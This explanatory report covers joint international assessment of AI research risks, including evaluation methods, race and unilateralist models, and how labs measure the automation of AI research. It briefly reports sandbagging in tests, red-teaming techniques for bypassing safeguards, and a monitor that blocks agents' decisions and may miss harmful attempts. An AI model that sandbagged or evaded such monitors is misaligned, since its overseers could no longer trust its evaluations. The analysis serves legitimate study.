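# Joint international assessment of the risks and benefits of AI research

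## What is assessed, and what governments, companies and universities each know

In a joint international assessment of AI research, governments, companies and universities from several countries work together to measure the harms and benefits that research may cause. Such assessments are still the exception. A company that trains a model usually tests it using its own staff and definitions, government agencies run whatever tests their access permits, and academics study the models they can get. Governments began to look for a better approach at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023.

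### What the words mean

AI research is the work of building, training and testing new AI systems, including a company's internal use of a system before any public release. Including internal use matters because leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 experts helped to prepare that survey of the evidence. A developer is a company that trains AI models, and its most capable general-purpose models are frontier models.

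Research can also have effects that no test of a finished product would detect. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) examines whether capabilities speed up more than safety as AI systems do more of the work of AI research, and whether human oversight can keep pace.

Bengio and colleagues define risk as a combination of a harm's probability and its severity, which are usually multiplied. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths and a one-in-ten chance of 100 deaths both give an expected toll of ten, although few people would respond to them in the same way. Benefit likewise combines the probability of a good outcome with its size. Both need to be measured against a baseline. A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already create, and its marginal benefit is calculated the same way. The Independent International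 Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN panel for short, reports that AI has helped to screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes and saved thousands from blindness, but it did so together with an existing care network that followed up with the patients. Working out how much the software contributed requires an estimate of how those patients would have fared without it.

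Assessment means finding out how likely and how large these harms and benefits are. Regulation means deciding what people may do about them and making them comply. The European Union's AI Office, a regulator, can demand documents from developers and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The UN panel has no such powers, and the United Nations' *AI explained*, a short public guide, calls the panel's role "scientific rather than regulatory". Verification means checking whether somebody kept a promise. A developer could follow its own safety policy fully and still release a dangerous model if the policy set the wrong risk threshold (the level of capability or risk at which the company has said it will act). People often confuse assessment with verification and take evidence for one as evidence for the other. Bengio and colleagues found few outside checks on whether developers follow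 their published safety frameworks, and they cite a study that found uneven fulfilment of earlier voluntary commitments.

A single company, government or university makes a separate assessment using its own evidence and definitions. In a joint assessment, several independent actors share at least one of the method, the evidence and the judgement. The term therefore covers two companies that test each other's models as well as a panel of scientists who agree on a reading of the published literature.

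Governments face what both the UN panel and Bengio's team call the evidence dilemma. They may lock in the wrong measure if they act early, or act too late if they wait for proof.

### The kinds of evidence

An automated evaluation gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the results by machine. A benchmark is a standard set of this kind, which lets people compare models. The method is cheap, and anyone with the same model and questions can repeat it. A high score shows that the model can produce right answers to those questions. It may show little more, because the answers may have been in the training data and a multiple-choice format lets a model reach the right option by a shortcut. A low score is even weaker evidence of what a model can do, because it depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools and computing budget.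 Models in experiments have also sometimes scored below their ability, a pattern that researchers call sandbagging. Benchmarks stop distinguishing the leading models once they all score near the top. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%, according to the UN panel. A good score also does not guarantee good conduct. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

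AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser, need a different sort of test. Evaluators build a practice environment, such as a simulated office, give the agent a goal and check whether it gets there. The UN panel reports that, in tests of this sort, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Results depend on the whole set-up, and a model that fails with one set of tools may succeed with better ones. The panel therefore wants evaluators to test the deployed system as a whole, including its tools, surroundings and users. Practice environments cost far more to build than a quiz, and few actors have paid for them. A test of one agent also cannot show what many agents will do when they interact.

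Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, looks for ways around a model's safeguards. Testers rephrase a forbidden request, split it into innocent-looking steps or put it in a language that the safety training barely covered. In one crowd-sourced effort that Bengio and colleagues cite, participants collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on state-of-the-art models. A successful attack proves that the safeguards can be bypassed, but failing to find one proves much less, since the outcome varies with who the testers are, how many rounds they get and what access they have. Some researchers doubt that the results are reproducible at all. A report of no successful attacks should give little reassurance if the team had only two weeks and a public chat window.

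An uplift study asks whether people do better with a model than without it. The researchers give one group the model and another group a baseline such as ordinary internet search, set both the same task, and subtract:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

If 30 of 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure with the model and 20 of 100 complete it without, the uplift is 10 percentage points. This comparison comes closer than any other test to measuring marginal risk. Trials of AI help with writing, coding and consulting use the same comparison to measure benefits. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use harmless substitute tasks and must judge how far the results apply to the real one. Similarly, the UN panel finds that it is not yet scientifically known whether gains on single tasks will add up to gains for a whole economy. Developers make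 decisions despite such uncertainty. In 2025 several released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to make biological weapons.

Assessors ask experts about questions that no experiment can answer, such as what AI systems will do in ten years or how a labour market will adjust. They may run a survey, collect forecasts or use the Delphi method, in which a panel answers several rounds of questionnaires and moves towards agreement. The results record informed opinion, which varies widely on when future capabilities will arrive. *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, an essay published in late 2024 on OECD.AI, the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, notes that estimates can differ by decades or even centuries. Climate scientists can constrain their forecasts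 with large datasets and agreed models, but AI researchers have no accepted equivalent. Experts who agree may still be wrong, because reading the same papers can lead them to the same error.

Incident databases record cases in which an AI system has caused harm or nearly done so. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology both maintain one, and EU law will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. A well-documented incident shows that a harm is possible but gives almost no indication of how common it is. The databases hold hundreds of reports, which "just scratch the surface" according to the OECD.AI essay. Turning a count of incidents into a rate requires knowing how often people used the systems without incident, and only the companies have that number. Harms that have never happened are missing from the records, however likely they may be.

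Monitoring after release tracks how a system behaves with real users, through anonymised totals of what people ask, user complaints and studies of outcomes. It catches problems that laboratory tests miss, but only after users have encountered them. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave patients clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. Monitoring also fails for open-weight models, because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them where the developer cannot observe their use. For much of AI research as defined above, monitoring starts too late, because a system that a company uses only internally has no outside users to complain.

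### Who holds what

Developers hold the models, and in 2025 the private sector produced 91% of notable AI models, according to the UN panel. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models (about 55%), institutions in China 35, and the rest of the world 13. Such counts commonly use a list kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, whose definition of "notable" is loose. A model qualifies by meeting any one of several criteria, including record benchmark results, more than a million monthly users or a training cost above $1 million. Computing power is more concentrated than model production. In 2025, the United States had 75% of the capacity in the 500 largest known clusters, private and public, while China had 15% and other countries 10%. These figures omit any cluster that its owner keeps secret.

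Developers know what data they trained their models on, which safety problems arose during development, how the models did on internal tests and what millions of people use them for. Some of their reasons for keeping this private are good, such as security and the protection of intellectual property, but outsiders still lack the information. The UN panel points out that the companies largely design their own evaluations, and that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Outsiders cannot simply repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020, a rate that would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027.

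A developer sees what its users type but has little idea which hostile groups are recruiting chemists. Governments know more about that. The American body that tests AI models is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its remit includes work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and with the intelligence agencies, as Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reported in 2025. Such a body can compare a test result with secret information about who might exploit it. Governments can also, in principle, compel developers to cooperate, but their powers differ greatly. The American body works through voluntary agreements with developers, while the EU's AI Office has the legal power to demand documents and run evaluations. The UN panel finds that even in advanced economies, most governments lack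 the technical staff to understand the changes they are supposed to govern.

University researchers know how to design controlled trials and how to tell whether a test measures what its makers claim, and they do not depend on sales of the model under study. But they have little access to closed models. Some of the most promising checks examine a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, and only the developer can run these on a closed model, unless it gives access to a trusted outside body. Companies that block accounts for suspicious use sometimes block safety researchers too. Open-weight models have eased the problem, since academics can study their internals without permission, but the findings may not apply to stronger models that developers keep private.

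AI researchers have followed the computing power to industry. According to the OECD.AI essay, 42% of new AI PhDs stayed in academia in 2011. By 2022 fewer than 20% did, and over 70% went to industry. These figures are old for such a fast-moving field, and newer ones might differ. If the trend has continued, a smaller share of the people able to do AI research now have the independence that universities offer.

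A single risk shows how the pieces fit. Suppose that someone wants to know how much extra harm a new model would cause each year by helping people to make a biological weapon. A rough estimate multiplies three quantities:

extra harm = A × (p₁ − p₀) × H

Here A is the number of serious attempts a year, p₁ and p₀ are the chances that an attempt succeeds with and without the model, and H is the average harm from a success. Intelligence services have the best view of A. Estimating p₁ − p₀ requires an uplift study on the unreleased model with its safeguards off. Only the developer can supply that model, but academics may be best placed to design the study. H is for public health researchers to estimate. The formula is crude, since a capable model might also raise A by tempting people who would otherwise never have tried. Even so, no company, ministry or university can fill it in using only its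 own information.

### From Bletchley to the UN panel

- November 2023: at the Bletchley summit 28 countries signed a declaration on AI, the attending governments started what became the International AI Safety Report, and the United Kingdom and the United States each founded an AI safety institute, a state-backed body that evaluates advanced AI.
- May 2024: at the Seoul summit 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models, and governments agreed to link their institutes in a network.
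- January 2025: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and his writing team published the first International AI Safety Report.
- February 2025: the British and American governments refused to sign the final statement of the Paris summit, and Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute.
- June 2025: the US government renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a title that it changed again in October 2026.
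- July 2025: members of the network held a joint exercise in testing AI agents.
- 2025: the UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity, and barred it from military questions.
- December 2025: the network dropped the word "safety" and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the British institute as coordinator.
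- February 2026: the second International AI Safety Report came out on the 3rd, a date given in BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's briefing on it, and India hosted the next summit from the 16th to the 20th.
- July 2026: on the 1st the UN panel released its preliminary report, which the United Nations (2026) presented as the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, five days before governments met in Geneva to discuss it.

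## How separate assessments mismeasure risk and misplace caution

Suppose five developers could each start the same risky training run, which would do more harm than good. All five want what is best for everyone, and each makes an honest estimate from its own tests. The run will probably still go ahead, because it takes only one developer to start it, and the developer with the most overoptimistic estimate is the most likely to do so. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

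The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item wins it and pays too much. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives the historical example of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there in the mid-nineteenth century. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, did it in 1859 because he expected little harm, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. It would have made no difference how many others had judged it a bad idea and held back.

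### One mistake out of five

In the model behind the curse, a project has a true value V, which is negative if the project does more harm than good. Each actor's estimate is V plus a random error, and an actor proceeds if its estimate is above 0. The errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them lie between −1 and +1. No actor is biased towards optimism, and the actors' errors are independent of one another.

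Let V be −1. An actor then goes wrong only if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. If p is that chance and N is the number of actors, the chance that at least one of them goes wrong is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

P is 50% with four actors, 58% with five and 82% with ten. Every new company that becomes able to do the research adds to the danger, even if it is just as careful as the others.

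The same arithmetic works in reverse when any one actor can block a project. If the project is worth +1 and needs the consent of all five actors, at least one of them will wrongly refuse 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues cite treaties that every signatory must ratify and the veto in the UN Security Council as examples. A joint assessment panel that publishes a finding only when every member government agrees will likewise suppress many true findings, although each member may refuse in good faith.

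Pooling the evidence reduces both errors. If the five actors share their estimates before anyone acts, their best joint estimate is the average. Independent errors partly cancel, so the average has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45. A project worth −1 would look good only if the average were too high by more than 1, which is over twice the standard deviation and happens 1.3% of the time. The table compares this with other ways of deciding under the same assumptions.

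| Rule for five actors | A project worth −1 goes ahead | A project worth +1 does not go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can start it | 58% | 0.01% |
| Any one can block it | 0.01% | 58% |
| One chosen actor decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| All follow the average estimate | 1.3% | 1.3% |

A vote does slightly worse than an average because it ignores how strongly each actor holds its view, but one extreme estimate cannot swing it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the choice of voters can still skew the result. A vote among those able to carry out a project leaves out anyone who never developed the ability because they thought the project was dangerous. A poll of frontier developers on whether frontier research is safe would have this defect.

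Actors who cannot talk to each other also have a remedy. Each can work out what the project would be worth if its own estimate were the highest in the group, and require a higher estimate before acting. In the paper's example, where true values vary around 0 as widely as the errors do, the best threshold rises from 0 for a lone actor to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. With four actors and a project worth −1, that threshold cuts the chance of a mistaken start from 50% to 9%. But it also means that nobody starts a project worth +1 in 6% of cases, whereas without the threshold somebody almost always would. The method requires every actor to know roughly how many others there are and to trust them to use the same rule, which is difficult for competitors in different countries.

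Scientists have occasionally done better by judging risk together and then deciding together how to respond. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, in which researchers join genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975, where they broadly agreed, without a vote, on guidelines for resuming.

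### Is the curse real outside the model?

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their argument. Much progress came from people who acted when their contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, builds its case on this admission. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that past societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from more independent action. Both replies are plausible, but neither is backed by a count of cases, so the historical question remains open.

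Armstrong (2016) offers a more useful qualification in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*. He accepts the mathematics and asks where the curse matters. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on to the next stage, because later trials are designed to catch such problems. Markets likewise depend on entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people think are worthless. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and he wrote that future AI would combine all three.

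A rough test of whether a joint assessment is worthwhile is whether a mistake could be corrected later. A company that overrates a new chatbot can withdraw it, but it can't withdraw an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. If an accident happens inside the company during training, no later trial can catch the mistake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that even developers who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe, and that this disagreement is enough to produce the curse.

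### When everyone makes the same mistake

The 1.3% figure depends on independent errors, and AI assessors are far from independent. They read the same papers, hire from the same universities and often use the same benchmarks. Correlation measures how closely their errors move together, from 0 for no connection to 1 for identical errors. With N actors and a correlation of r, the standard deviation of the average error is

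√(r + (1 − r)/N)

If five actors' errors have a correlation of 0.5 instead of being independent, the chance that at least one acting separately wrongly starts the project falls from 58% to 41%, since they tend to be wrong on the same occasions. The chance that their pooled estimate is wrong rises from 1.3% to 10%. Adding more members to the pool can lower that chance only to about 8%, because averaging removes only the part of each error that the others do not share.

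A constant shared error is worse. Suppose every assessor relies on a benchmark that misses the same danger, so that all their estimates are 0.8 too high, while their other errors remain independent. A project worth −1 then looks, on average, as if it were worth −0.2. Five actors who pool their estimates will wrongly go ahead 33% of the time. That is still much better than acting separately, in which case at least one of them would wrongly go ahead 93% of the time, but it is about twice the error rate of a single actor whose tests do not have the flaw.

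If the shared error is greater than 1, pooling can do harm. With a shared error of 1.2, a single assessor approves the bad project 58% of the time, and a pool of five approves it 67% of the time. A pool of a thousand would approve it almost every time, and the number of signatures would make the mistaken approval look very convincing.

The literature on the curse offers little on this problem. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) address it in the notes to *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper. They treat optimism bias as a separate matter because it raises the risk even for a single actor. They also concede that real actors would have overlapping information, which would require a far more complex model, though they cite a finding that majority votes can tolerate some correlation.

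A shared method makes the results of a joint assessment comparable, but it also makes the assessors likely to miss the same things. They can reduce this problem by using methods that fail in different ways and by recording their own estimates before they see anyone else's. A second laboratory that repeats the first one's test with the same questions mainly checks whether the first carried out the test correctly.

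### Caution spent in the wrong place

Besides deciding whether to go ahead, somebody must decide where to use safety staff, testing time and the willingness to slow down, all of which are limited.

Consider two lines of research. Without any precautions, the first has an expected harm of 10 and the second 40. Each unit of caution spent on a line removes about 63% of the harm that remains there, so that x units multiply the harm by e^(−x), where e is about 2.718. There are 2 units in all. The harm left over is

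10e^(−x₁) + 40e^(−x₂), with x₁ + x₂ = 2

The best split of caution is the one where a little more would prevent the same amount of harm on either line. This split puts 0.31 units on the first line and 1.69 on the second, leaving a harm of about 7.4 on each, or 14.7 in total.

Suppose the assessors put the two harms at 30 and 20. Their total is right, but they mistakenly think the first line is more dangerous, so they put 1.20 units of caution there and 0.80 on the second. This leaves a harm of 3.0 on the first line and 18.0 on the second, for a total of 21.0, which is 43% more than the 14.7 possible with the same effort. An even split, which requires no measurements, would have left 18.4. To get down to 14.7 with their mistaken proportions, they would need about 2.84 units of caution, 42% more than they have. The excess caution on the first line might also delay any benefits of that research.

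Separate assessment makes it easy to misplace caution. One company may count every near miss as a harm while another counts only actual damage. Both counts may be sensible within each company, but nobody can use them to decide which company needs more caution. Developers have already used different definitions to measure the automation of their own research, and when some of them paused work in 2026, each decided separately what to stop.

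A joint method would help here even if it had a large shared error. If it doubled both estimates, to 20 and 80, the assessors would still split their 2 units in the best way, because the split depends only on the ratio between the harms. So a joint assessment may deserve more trust for ranking dangers than for judging whether a danger is acceptable, because the same doubling could easily change a decision about whether to proceed or how much caution to take overall.

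The example simplifies reality in two ways. Precautions may work far better on one line than on the other, in which case knowing the ratio of the harms is not enough. Caution also doesn't move freely between companies, since a developer's safety team won't work for its rival. A government that sets requirements for both could shift effort from one to the other, and it would be the main user of such a ranking.

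### When the estimate is right and the decision is still wrong

All of this assumes that actors want the best for everyone and fail only because they are ignorant. Better measurement does not help when a self-interested actor goes wrong because its own interest differs from the common good, a possibility that Bostrom and colleagues note in the working paper.

Suppose a project has a benefit of 10 for the company that runs it and none for anybody else. Its expected harm is 40, of which the company will bear a tenth. The project's net value is 10 − 4 = +6 for the company and 10 − 40 = −30 for the world as a whole. The company has estimated the harm correctly, but most of it falls on others, and economists call that part an externality. Even if an international panel confirmed the figure of 40, the company would still want to go ahead.

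If the harm is below 10, the project is good for the world as a whole. The company would stop for its own sake only if the harm exceeded 100. Between 10 and 100, the project is good for the company but bad for the world, and only something like a law, a liability rule or public pressure can change the decision. An assessment may help people design such measures, but its figures alone do not give the company a reason to stop.

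In several models of AI competition, each side weighs only its own gains and losses. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two players race towards very powerful AI. Each counts only its own loss from ruin, whereas a planner who cared about both would count the losses of both. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats rivalry between states as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by defecting but both end up worse off. Each state values its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so one that pauses alone loses ground by its own measure. If safety work slows progress, both cut it to the minimum, even if neither has misjudged the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into three parts: impatience for early rewards, the externality (harm to others that each racer leaves out of its decision),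 and the contest for the prize. Better estimates of risk would not remove any of them.

Still, ignorance can affect what an actor sees as its interest. In the *Strategic Preemption* model, an actor that fears disaster and believes itself safer than its rival has a reason to race faster so that the less careful rival doesn't finish first. The actors who worry most may therefore race hardest. If two rivals each believe they are the safer one, at least one is wrong, and a common test of their safety work could reveal the mistake.

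Self-interest can also favour restraint if the danger is great enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) calculates thresholds of catastrophic risk above which a pause is a state's own best response. Its central case assumes a 15% risk, based on expert surveys that it concedes are very uncertain. A state near its threshold would therefore have a selfish reason to pay for better measurement of the risk.

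In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar result for two firms that care only about profit. Each firm can change its speed of development at any time, while a safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is above that threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The economists look for equilibria, in which neither firm can do better by changing only its own plan. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and pacing, in which the leader waits for safety to catch up, is the only one when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen. They add that firms that also took society's losses into account would find it easier to hold back.

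Unlike the firms in this model, real firms don't know how large the risk is. A credible joint finding of high risk could move them from racing to pacing even if they acted only out of self-interest. A joint finding of low risk would also encourage them to race, and if that finding rested on a shared error, it would encourage them to race when the risk was actually high.

### The danger of knowing what rivals can do

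Joint assessments produce information about capabilities as well as risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known reason to worry about this. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the enmity between the teams, so at an enmity of 1, a team considers losing to a rival whose AI succeeds as bad as a disaster.

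With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give these results:

- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose complete safety and the chance of disaster is 0%.
- If each knows only its own, it sets its safety at half its capability, and the chance is 33%.
- If both know both, the leader sets its safety equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1, and the chance is 42%. A leader only 0.3 ahead accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

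When capabilities are private, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, and it can win while weak only if its rival is even weaker. When capabilities are public, the winner is reckless whenever the two teams are close. A joint assessment that published an accurate league table of capabilities would raise these teams' chance of disaster from 33% to 42%.

The result doesn't hold under all settings, though. Armstrong and colleagues note that public information can be safer when enmity is low and capability matters little. If enmity and maximum capability are both halved, private knowledge leads to disaster 56% of the time and public knowledge 42%. The number of teams can also matter more than what they know. With five teams and the original settings, the chance of disaster is 60% even if nobody knows anything, and about 67% with either private or public knowledge.

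Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed the assumption that the best performer always wins. Research involves luck, so in their version a team i that competes with a team j wins with probability

exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ))

where k is capability minus safety and m is the decisiveness of the race. A team with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. Cutting corners therefore gains little in an indecisive race and a great deal in a decisive one. Disclosure has two opposite effects. Rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, and rivals who discover that they are close cut their safety drastically. In the main simulation, which assumes high enmity, public information is the more dangerous kind only when m is above about 6.

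Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurriedly built missiles. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Real disclosure might have prevented that race. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, a genuine public demonstration by a close rival, had the opposite effect. The American government had been content to run its space programme slowly, but after Sputnik it treated the programme with new urgency. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it.

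*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study with human participants, is consistent with the missile case. If people take more risks when they think they are behind, correcting a competitor's false belief that it is behind should make a race safer, but confirming a true one may not.

It is hard to say whether AI development is above or below the line, because decisiveness is difficult to quantify, as Emery-Xu and colleagues concede. They suggest that it is low early in a field, when nobody knows which approach will work, and rises as the goal becomes clearer. They also find that safety falls when it depends on the losers of a race as well as the winner, since each actor then gets only part of the benefit of its own care. This fits AI fairly well, because a company can cause an accident without being in the lead.

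In both of these race models, the players choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other, although real developers can. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that watch each other and can stop permanently at any time. When the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, there is a limit on how far the race can go. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, a firm gains nothing by stopping, and racing until disaster can become an equilibrium.

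In *Racing to Ruin*, trust between firms matters as much as how quickly they learn what their rivals are doing. If each firm thinks its rival will quite likely never stop, whatever happens, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster news can make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Still faster news removes that temptation. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds that hidden progress inside companies undermines restraint, since a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices. So the case for secrecy is strongest when rivals cannot respond to what they learn, and weakens when they can make their restraint depend on what the others do.

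### What is safer to share

Evidence about the hazard itself is usually the safest thing to share. Reports of how a safeguard failed, how often a model misbehaves in a given test and which precautions worked can correct a mistaken estimate without revealing who is ahead. Sharing this evidence can still do harm, because people may take more risks with a technology once they think it has become safer. If a new precaution cuts the chance of an accident from 10% to 5% per experiment, and a laboratory responds by running three experiments instead of one, the overall chance rises from 10% to 14%.

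Definitions and test methods are also fairly safe to share, and separate assessors need them to compare their results. Sharing the exact test questions is riskier, because developers might train on them and spoil the test.

Reliable news that a rival has stopped, or has stayed within an agreed limit, supports restraint if it arrives quickly. Publishing exact scores and rankings is riskier. It may persuade the weaker side that racing is pointless when the gap is wide or the outcome still depends mostly on luck, but it could make both sides race harder when the race is close and decisive. An evaluator would avoid part of this problem by keeping everyone's results confidential and reporting only whether each developer is below a common risk threshold, though the first report that a developer had crossed it would still reveal who was ahead. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic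 Energy Agency, examines a bargain in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous one.

Instructions for building a dangerous capability are the least suitable information to share, even among assessors. As Bostrom and colleagues observe, people may disagree about whether disclosure itself is wise, and in that case the unilateralist's curse applies to the assessors. If 20 people hold a secret and each has an independent 5% chance of deciding that the public should know it, the chance that it gets out is 64%. With five people, the chance is 23%.

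## How companies measured the automation of AI research

In September 2026 two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, each published figures on how much of their AI research is now done by AI systems. This matters because AI that speeds up AI research could produce dangerous capabilities before safety work or laws catch up. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human help. Both companies said they wanted to show the public what was happening inside them. But they measured different things, and neither company's figures match the one Google gives for how much of its code AI writes.

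### What each company counted

Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index rates research work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works alone. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, AI at AL3 "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic reported that Claude, its family of models, led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and no measured area had reached AL5.

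Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to do the rating. The figures depend heavily on where the company drew the line between AL3 and AL4. At least 64% of the work was at AL3 in August, so a slightly more generous rater could have moved a third of that up a level and reported 47% instead of 26%. Outsiders can't check the line because the records are private.

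OpenAI announced a milestone instead of a share. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it said it now had an automated research intern, meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate. OpenAI did publish success rates, using an automated classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them. The rates exclude unclear cases. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

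OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as a workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a bug adds one workday to the count whether or not it fixes the bug.

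Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 statement by Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. Google's new code presumably includes code for maps, email and advertising, so the figure barely measures the automation of AI research.

| Figure | Numerator | Denominator | Rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 26% | Research work that Claude "leads" | All AI research work in the index | Anthropic's own models |
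| OpenAI, 3.1 | Agents' running time in eight-hour days | Workdays of human research staff | None (a count of hours) |
| OpenAI, over half | Successful 4–8 hour tasks with a human intervention | All successful tasks of that length | OpenAI's automated classifier |
| Google, 50% | New code that AI generated | All new code at the company | Google itself |

OpenAI's ratio means that agents did 3.1/(3.1 + 1), or 76%, of all workdays. Comparing this share with Google's 50% and Anthropic's 26% does not give a reliable ranking, because Anthropic's position depends on which of its own figures is used. The 26% figure puts it well behind Google, but Anthropic also says in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May, which would put it well ahead of Google.

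Adding the figures together doesn't work either, because the same work can be counted more than once. If an agent spends an afternoon writing code for an experiment, that afternoon could count as running time, as new code and as AI-led work. Averaging 26% and 50% is meaningless too, because the two percentages measure different things. A government would learn very little from these numbers about which company's research needed more caution.

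AI's share of the work can also rise without AI taking over anything that people used to do. A company might have 100 research tasks a week, 10 of them led by AI. If it adds 50 routine checks that nobody bothered with when people had to do them, and gives them all to AI, then AI leads 60 of 150 tasks, or 40%, although people still lead the same 90. For this reason, a reader commented on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that "fraction of work done by AIs" is a relatively useless measure. That goes a bit far, because Anthropic's rise from under 1% to 26% in six months probably reflects a real change even if the level means little, provided that its raters kept the same standard and the mix of work didn't shift too much.

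Anthropic's figures on safety have a similar weakness. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research. Among AI-driven research, the share was about 12%. Both figures may be right, but a company that wanted to look careful could quote the second. Raj also reports Anthropic's caution that safety research can take a lot of time without much computing power.

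In August, Anthropic ran about 30,000 research and engineering agents at a time on its main internal platform. The agents made over a billion decisions that month, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or at least 21,000. The low rate could mean that the agents seldom tried anything harmful or that the monitor missed most of their harmful attempts. Telling which would require an estimate of how many it missed.

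### Has AI doubled the pace of research?

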